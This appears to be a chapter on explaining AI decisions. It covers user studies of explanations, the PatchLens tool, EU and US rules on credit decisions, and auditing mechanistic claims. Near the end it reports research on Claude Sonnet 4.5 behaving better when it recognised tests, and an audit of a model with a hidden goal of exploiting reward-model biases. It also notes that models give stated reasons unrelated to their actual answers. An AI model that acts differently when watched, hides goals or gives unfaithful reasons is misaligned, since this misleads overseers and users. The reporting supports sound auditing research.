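Developers can test an explanation by changing something because of it and seeing whether the system improves. This is more direct than asking them to describe a plot. Orgad and colleagues collect such cases, many of which trace problems to training data. Koh and Liang (2017) used influence functions to find mislabelled examples and made a model more accurate. Agia and colleagues (2025) used them to find the demonstrations that were making a robot perform worse, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original training data.

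Findings about training data are useful for repairing a model because the remedy is obvious: remove the harmful examples and retrain. But this doesn't require anyone to understand the model, since a program can score the examples and the developer can delete the ones with the worst scores. Such repairs show that the scores are useful, but are weak evidence that they helped a person understand the model.

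Mechanistic findings have also led to repairs. In one case, researchers stopped a model with a hidden goal from giving unwanted advice to call 911 by inhibiting some of its features. This repair required some understanding of the model, because the researchers chose which features to inhibit by working out what each one represented.

Orgad and colleagues list further uses, such as editing a model's weights to correct a fact or choosing which examples to put in a prompt, but admit that such successes are a small fraction of the research. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, reviewers flagged more than a fifth of the submissions as not actionable enough. A fair test compares a repair with the simplest alternative, and mechanistic methods often do worse, as with the emoticon edit and the AxBench benchmark.

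### What people prefer

To find out which explanations users prefer, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk several explanations of the same decision by a neural network (*How Can I Explain This to You?*, 2020). They tested decisions about images, text, audio and sensor readings. People preferred similar training examples in every domain except text, where they preferred LIME's highlighted words.

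Whether users like an explanation can also depend on whether it makes the system look good. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The effects of example-based explanations in a machine learning interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a game in which a neural network tries to recognise sketches. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, some users saw typical drawings of what they had tried to draw. Others saw drawings that looked like their own but showed different things.

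Suppose someone draws an avocado that the network can't identify. One kind of example shows her how other people draw avocados, and another might show her pears that look like her drawing. Users who saw typical drawings felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Showing users similar drawings of other things did not always improve their opinion of the system, possibly because it exposed the network's limits. A company that chose explanations by user satisfaction would probably drop the pears, even though they better explain why the network failed.

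### What people can predict

A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal used two versions of this test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), with models that classified film reviews and models that predicted income from personal data. In the first version, participants studied some of a model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They did not see explanations for the new inputs, since these could have revealed the model's outputs. In the second, they saw one input with its output and predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input.

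The researchers compared LIME, a method based on rules, a method based on small steps towards a different output, a network that classifies by prototype, and a combination of all four. They found clear evidence only that LIME helped with the personal data and that prototypes helped people predict the effect of a change. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

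This makes preferences a poor substitute for a test of understanding. It also fits the experiments in which images helped people predict when a unit would be active but hardly helped them work out which part of a picture activated it. People seem to learn something from explanations, but what they learn depends on the question they have to answer.

### What people decide

Users usually want to make a good decision, and predicting the model is at most a step towards that. They have to notice when the model is wrong. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 laypeople and 11 experts. Participants saw a photograph and the label an image classifier had given it, and decided whether to accept the label. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the most similar photographs from the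 training data.

Heatmaps were no more effective than the similar photographs. When telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps were less accurate than the classifier on its own, probably because a heatmap over a dog's face looks equally sensible whether the label is right or wrong. A photograph of another dog of the supposed breed gives the user something to compare with the original picture. The automatic scores researchers use to evaluate heatmaps also correlated poorly with how well people did.

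Experts do use heatmaps in other ways. Zednik suggests that an operator could use one to find a data-entry mistake. If a risk score looks far too high, the cause is more likely to be an entry that contributed a lot to it, such as a date of birth in the wrong format, than a misspelled surname. The operator already suspects an error and wants to know where to look, whereas the participants who judged dogs had to decide whether there was an error at all.

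These experiments, from 2019 to 2021, used image classifiers and other systems with a fixed set of labels. The results may not apply to today's language models, which write long answers to almost any question. According to Lincroft and colleagues, most of the evidence on how users read explanations still concerns methods that score inputs, and most of it comes from outside language models.

### Non-experts inside a language model

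If the theory of roles is right, showing users the inside of a language model should help them little. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, a website that lets people without AI training look inside one. It displays a model's activations as a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the token closest to that activation, found by applying the model's last step early. Users can perform activation patching by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's.

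They first ran a workshop with 13 philosophy students, who read activations in a programming notebook. One student gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". In the middle layers, "steward" ranked high, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could not say what this showed about the model in general. Most of the group could likewise produce an intriguing result from one prompt but struggled to design an experiment to test whether it was typical.

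For the main experiment, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI, although most used generative AI several times a week. They randomly assigned 32 participants to use PatchLens, running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with a guided tutorial. The other 29 used Transformer Explainer, an established website that shows how the components of a small language model work. Afterwards, all 61 answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

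The PatchLens group got 7.44 questions right on average, and the Transformer Explainer group got 8.66. This does not settle which website taught more, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for PatchLens to 0.34 more. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 questions or more. Transformer Explainer may therefore have a sizeable advantage, but PatchLens is unlikely to have a large one.

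One question was also unfair to the PatchLens group, because all its answers mentioned the model's weights, a term their tutorial didn't use. Without that question, the gap falls to 0.91. Nobody took the test before using the websites, and there was no group without a website, so the experiment can't show how much either group learned.

The groups differed more clearly in what they did. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. Many PatchLens users adapted experiments from its tutorial. For example, the tutorial used a prompt about a favourite colour the user had supposedly mentioned earlier, to show that the prompt is the model's only input. One participant tried the same thing with a favourite pet. The tutorial probably explains some of the difference between the groups, because it supplied 18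 prompts and invited people to try their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with a single default sentence.

PatchLens users also found the work slightly less demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. They complained mostly about operating the website, whereas users of Transformer Explainer complained more about jargon and missing background knowledge. This suggests that the subject may not be what keeps non-experts away from mechanisms. But PatchLens users rated their understanding higher than their answers justified on six of the nine topics, compared with one topic in the other group. These figures rest on one or a few questions per topic.

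The website moves one activation at a time, between one pair of prompts. As the clock with five numbers showed, a single patch can easily suggest the wrong conclusion, and a beginner is less likely to notice this than a researcher who tries every layer and many prompts. Participants in the test also did not have to predict a model's answer or decide whether to trust it. So even if PatchLens had clearly won, the test would not have shown that mechanistic explanations help people use a model.

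### Knowing how chatbots work

Two recent experiments, summarised by Lincroft and colleagues, address that question more directly. Both taught people about language models in general instead of explaining a particular output. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a short lesson on how a language model works and where it fails. The lesson did not reduce how often people accepted ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. Clerc and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop, after which people were better at rephrasing their queries and judging the answers.

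The first result shows why lower trust doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. A user who becomes more suspicious and rejects a quarter of them at random avoids 5 bad recommendations but loses 20 good ones. To do better than following the chatbot every time, she needs a way to tell the bad recommendations from the good, which a general lesson about next-word prediction doesn't provide. The workshop may have worked better because it was longer or because it taught people what to do, but we can't tell which because the two experiments used different lessons and different tests.

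### The reasons a model writes for itself

Users of language models most often see explanations that the model itself writes. Researchers also use such explanations widely. Calderon and Reichart found natural-language explanations in nearly half of the papers from fields outside language processing.

According to the theory of roles, a model's own explanations of its answers are ideal for users, because they discuss incomes and debts instead of weights, use words the reader knows, and allow follow-up questions. But they aren't necessarily true. The model produces its reasons in the same way as any other text, and it can write a good reason that had nothing to do with its answer, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. If people's ratings of explanations don't predict how much the explanations help, people are likely to give a fluent explanation more credit than it deserves.

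Users can check a model's stated reason without access to its internals by treating the reason as a prediction of how the model will respond when the input changes. Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess an application, and the model recommends refusal "because of the two missed payments". The bank can remove the missed payments, leave everything else unchanged and ask again. If the model still recommends refusal, the stated reason was at best one of several. The bank can also change something the model did not mention, such as the applicant's name. If that changes the recommendation, the stated reason left out something important. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the bank has to run each version many times.

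A reason that passes these checks is a reliable guide to the model's behaviour on similar applications, which may be all the bank needs. But the checks don't show that the model reached its answer in the way the reason describes. A loan officer is also unlikely to run dozens of altered versions of an application before acting on the model's answer, so developers have to do most of this checking earlier, when they decide whether to show users the model's reasons.

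## What regulators, auditors and affected people need

A bank can alter an application and rerun its model as often as it likes, but a refused applicant can't because she doesn't have the model. She sees one decision and wants to understand it or get it changed. Regulators and auditors often have better access, but they want to know whether the system obeys a rule in all the cases it handles.

An explanation of why a system made one decision may not help someone check whether it treats groups alike, or vice versa. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people and truthfully tells each of them that the reason was missed payments. An examiner who reads all 100 letters still can't tell whether the bank refuses people born abroad more often than others with the same record, because the letters don't mention anyone who got a loan. A finding that the bank treats both groups alike, in turn, wouldn't tell an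 applicant why the bank refused her.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, set out what a person affected by an automated decision can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy.

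CK asked the agency to explain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

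The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This is loosely a parameter-based explanation, but it isn't helpful. Suppose a score is the average of three factors, and someone gets 90, 50 and 10. Knowing that each factor counts for a third doesn't tell that person which one was low, or why. The information CK received also showed her to have very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with what had happened.

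An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had told her too little, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had done enough. CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The agency would also have to hand over the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

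### The procedure actually applied

The Court of Justice ruled that CK has a genuine right to an explanation. The agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the agency used them, but the press release is not binding.

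The judges based this on the purpose of the explanation. The GDPR also gives people the right to contest an automated decision and to put their side of the case, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. So sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency also can't use the complexity of its system to excuse not explaining it.

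The ruling doesn't exclude every formula. A bank that used the three-parameter score could publish the formula with a sentence about each parameter, and would have a good case that this is concise and intelligible. A file of network weights would not meet that standard, which fits Zednik's view that parameter values are the wrong kind of element for explaining a system to many people.

The Court also suggested that the agency could instead tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For profiling like this, the Austrian court could find that sufficient. Such an explanation is counterfactual, much like those Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

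Accepting a counterfactual is in slight tension with the requirement to describe the procedure, because systems that follow different procedures can have the same counterfactuals. The judges said only that the Austrian court could accept one, so a single counterfactual may not always be enough for other companies. A counterfactual also would not have explained why CK's information showed good credit when the phone company had refused her. The Court held that the agency must explain any difference between its actual profiling and the result it gave her.

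The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. An agency that gives a sensible reason that its system did not use has not complied, even if the customer is satisfied. It is less clear how a customer would discover this. The Austrian court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice confirmed that she can check the accuracy of her own data, but it did not add a general right to all the information she would need to check the explanation.

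### Trade secrets and other people's records

The agency had argued that it could not tell CK more without revealing a trade secret. Austrian law supported the agency, because the law normally denied people access to their data when this would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores of other customers that the expert wanted CK to have.

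Counterfactuals appeal to companies partly because they don't disclose a formula, but they can reveal more than a company expects. The applicant with one missed payment would have got her loan with an income of 46 thousand, or with an income of 30 thousand and a clean record. If she knows that the score is a weighted sum of these two inputs, she can work out the bank's whole rule: applicants need an income of 30 thousand, plus 16 thousand for each missed payment. Two counterfactuals for a large network would reveal far less, although a competitor who collected thousands of them could train a model to imitate the network.

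Explanations that use similar cases raise a privacy problem. If a bank tells an applicant that it also refused Omar because of his debts, it has revealed his debts to a stranger. Leaving out his name may not protect him if the applicant can recognise him from his age, job and street. Prototypes and training examples carry the same risk when they are real records. A counterfactual avoids this risk because the bank makes it by altering the applicant's own data.

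People may also find decisions less fair when the explanation is a similar case. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues described automated decisions to people, such as those about loans and insurance quotes, and asked how just they were. Each explanation gave the influence of each input, the changes that would have altered the result, a similar case from the training data, or statistics about people in the same categories. Participants who saw several kinds of explanation tended to find decisions less just when they were explained by a similar case. When each participant saw only one kind, the kind of explanation had no clear effect, and differences between the situations mattered more. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best way to explain such decisions.

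Low ratings don't necessarily mean the explanation is at fault. If a bank really refuses people because they resemble someone who defaulted, a similar case shows them what the bank is doing, and they may be right to think it unfair. A company that chose explanations by how fair they made its decisions seem would have a reason to avoid showing similar cases.

### When a person makes the decision

At many banks, a loan officer looks at the score and then decides, so the GDPR's right may not apply. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides a separate right for cases like this. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people for credit or jobs. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. Anyone who believes that such a decision has harmed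 their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Explaining how a risk score affected a loan decision requires information that nobody can get from the network. Suppose a loan officer sees a high risk score, reads the applicant's payslips and refuses her. She would want to know whether he would have refused her without the score, and whether he ever overrules it. An account of the hidden units can explain the score, but the bank also has to look at how its staff use the scores.

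It is hard to determine when people can start using this right. The page *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The amended timetable in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still has the Act as a whole applying from 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on paper the right already exists.

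But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the types of system that Article 86 covers. The Act's wording leaves it unclear whether people can demand an explanation of a credit score before then. A bank could argue that they can't, because no credit score counts as high-risk until that date. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems *listed* in an annex to the Act, which already includes credit scoring.

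Systems already in use may remain exempt for longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official transitional rule, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems introduced before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. (Systems for public authorities have a separate rule.) A bank that introduced its score in 2025 and never redesigned it might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR has no such exemption for older systems, so CK's right does not depend on when the agency built its score.

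### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American law requires less but is more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can request these reasons. "You did not reach the required score" does not count as a reason. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders can't avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex for them to explain. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew its guidance.

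The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways for a lender to find the reasons for a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the lender names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

The choice of comparison group can change the answer. Suppose the applicant earns 40 thousand and has missed one payment. People who only just pass earn 38 thousand on average, all applicants earn an average of 50 thousand, and both groups have missed an average of 0.5 payments.

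| Factor | Her points compared with people who just passed | Her points compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first comparison gives missed payments as the only reason for the refusal, while the second puts the applicant's income first. Both are input attributions that are faithful to the formula, but they use different starting points, and the applicant would need to know which one the lender used before deciding how to respond. The lender also doesn't have to tell her how large a change would have been enough for approval, which a counterfactual would show.

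The duties towards affected people therefore call for different explanations:

| Duty | What the person can demand | What would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | A plain account of which data counted and how, with counterfactuals |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An account of how staff used the output, with the main inputs behind it |
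| US credit law | The specific principal reasons | Input attribution, put into words |

None of these duties requires a mechanistic explanation. The lender may still need one itself, because "missed payments" is a true reason only if the network relied on them. With a large network, this can be hard to establish from its inputs and outputs alone.

### What developers have to write down

The AI Act relies heavily on documents to inform examiners. Developers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation that shows the system meets the Act's requirements and gives authorities what they need to check this. It must include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, where the training data came from and how the developers tested the system. Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger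 ones can use a simplified form.

Developers also have to give the organisations that use their systems instructions covering each system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and how to interpret its output. A bank that bought its risk score from another company would rely on these instructions to explain a refusal, so vague instructions will make its explanation vague. For credit scoring, these duties apply from December 2027.

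Other duties already apply to developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. According to the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), since August 2025 these developers have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. A publisher can learn from the summary what sort of material went into a model, but would need methods for tracing outputs to training data to find out which documents influenced a particular answer.

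The developer writes all these documents, so authorities also need ways to check them. For high-risk systems, authorities can inspect the documentation and the training data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found that tests and documents are not enough.

The Omnibus gave wider powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office can question staff, appoint outside auditors, and order companies to explain their systems and provide access to them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that developed the model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. A company that refuses can face penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Bodies that protect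 fundamental rights can also get the documents through the national authorities. An equality body that suspects a lender of treating people born abroad unfairly could therefore start with those documents instead of the refusal letters.

### Access is not an explanation

Suppose the equality body obtains the lender's whole model. It can run any test it likes, which is an advantage over reading letters. For example, it can take 3,000 real applications, change only the place of birth and see whether the score changes. It may find that the model has no input for place of birth. But an address or a foreign first employer could reveal much the same thing, and the equality body can't tell which combinations of inputs do so just by reading the weights. It still has to work out what the lender is doing, even though it has everything that determines the scores.

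Examiners can rarely test every possible application. Even if an application consisted of only 60 yes-or-no answers, trying every combination at a million a second would take about 36,500 years. So examiners have to choose what to test, and a hypothesis helps them choose.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold the people who run a system to account. The code that trains a model reveals little about the rule the model learned. An outsider also can't tell from published code whether the organisation used the same code for its real decisions. They recommend building systems so that the organisation can prove certain facts without disclosing everything. In outline, it would work like this for a lender:

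1. Before making any decisions, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a fingerprint of its model. The commitment doesn't reveal the model, but the lender can't later pass off a different model as the original.
2. For each decision, the lender keeps a record that links the applicant's data to the score.
3. If someone challenges a score, the lender uses a technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model produced it from those data, without revealing the model.

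This would have been useful to CK, whose information did not match the assessment that led to her refusal. The agency could have proved which rule it had applied to her without revealing its formula. But the proof shows only that the agency applied the same rule to her as to everyone else. A rule that penalised people for their address would pass, as long as the agency applied it consistently. CK would still need an explanation of what the rule does in order to object to it, and an examiner would still have to test its effects.

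### Making a mechanistic claim auditable

A lender might answer the equality body by saying that its engineers found the feature the network used to infer that people were born abroad, and switched it off. An examiner needs some way to check such claims about a network's internals, because even peer-reviewed accounts can conflict, as they did over how networks combine shuffles.

Lan and colleagues list common mistakes in mechanistic research, with a check for each. Applied to this lender, their checks would look something like this:

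- **Cherry-picking:** The engineers may have shown the feature only on applications where it worked well. The examiner should ask for results on a random sample, including the failures.
- **Explanations that don't generalise:** The label may fit the engineers' data and nothing else. The examiner should test it on new and altered applications.
- **Missing baselines:** The method might find a "born abroad" feature in any network. The engineers should run it on an untrained network too, where it ought to fail.
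- **Correlation without causation:** A feature that merely goes along with being born abroad may have no effect on the score. The engineers should change it and record what happens to the score.
- **Missed cases:** Because of feature absorption, the feature may ignore people from one country. The examiner should check how many of the relevant applicants it picks up.

The last check matters most to someone the lender has treated unfairly. If the feature misses a third of the people born abroad, switching it off may not change how the network treats that third.

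Lan and colleagues also propose recording which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on. If someone later refutes one of these, the examiner can see which claims are now in doubt. They point to other fields with shared standards, such as biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum to report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once.

Their paper calls for such a system, and the checks are still quite general. They warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong, and that nobody should trust an auditing system for networks until researchers have tested and refined it in practice.

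To carry out these checks, an examiner would need the lender to provide the model, the applications it used and the code for its experiments, as well as a written report. It would also help if the lender said in advance what should happen when the examiner switches the feature off, so that a wrong prediction could count against the claim.

A program like the one Wu and colleagues wrote for shuffles would meet an even stronger standard, because its guarantee holds even if the explanation is partly wrong. An examiner could run it without trusting the researchers, but nobody knows how to write one for a network that makes lending decisions.

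### Evidence from inside, or tests of results?

There is a good case for regulators to judge models only by what they do, rather than requiring developers to explain how the models work internally. A law against discrimination, for example, concerns how a lender treats people, and outcome tests measure this directly. These tests work for any kind of model, other people can repeat them, and their results don't depend on what someone decided to call a feature.

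Mechanistic explanations of large models are also still too incomplete for anyone to certify much from them, as the gaps in the attribution graphs showed. If regulators demanded them from every developer, many would probably submit their most convincing diagrams, and few examiners could tell the good ones from the bad.

Tests cover only the cases someone tried. If changing the place of birth doesn't change the decision in any of 3,000 randomly chosen applications, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in fewer than about one in 1,000. For a lender that makes a million decisions a year, that could still mean almost 1,000 people. The figure holds only for applications like those in the test.

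A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Language models may do something similar without anyone intending it. In its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic described internal representations related to the model treating a scenario as artificial. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved more in some tests. This suggests that some of the good results depended partly on the model recognising the test. The researchers could not have got this evidence from conversations alone.

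*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of the two approaches. Four teams investigated the model that had a hidden goal of exploiting reward models' biases, without being told what the goal was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model rather than searching the training data. Four teams and one deliberately altered model are also too few to show how often such an investigation would succeed.

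Evidence from inside a model is currently much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If an auditor finds a feature that seems to make a lender's model reject people born abroad, the auditor can check this interpretation by using it to choose applications that the model should treat unfairly, then running them. If the auditor finds no such feature, the model may not discriminate, or the method may have missed the part that does. A regulator can therefore reasonably treat a mechanistic finding as grounds for further tests, but shouldn't accept a lender's failure to find a harmful mechanism as proof that its model has none.
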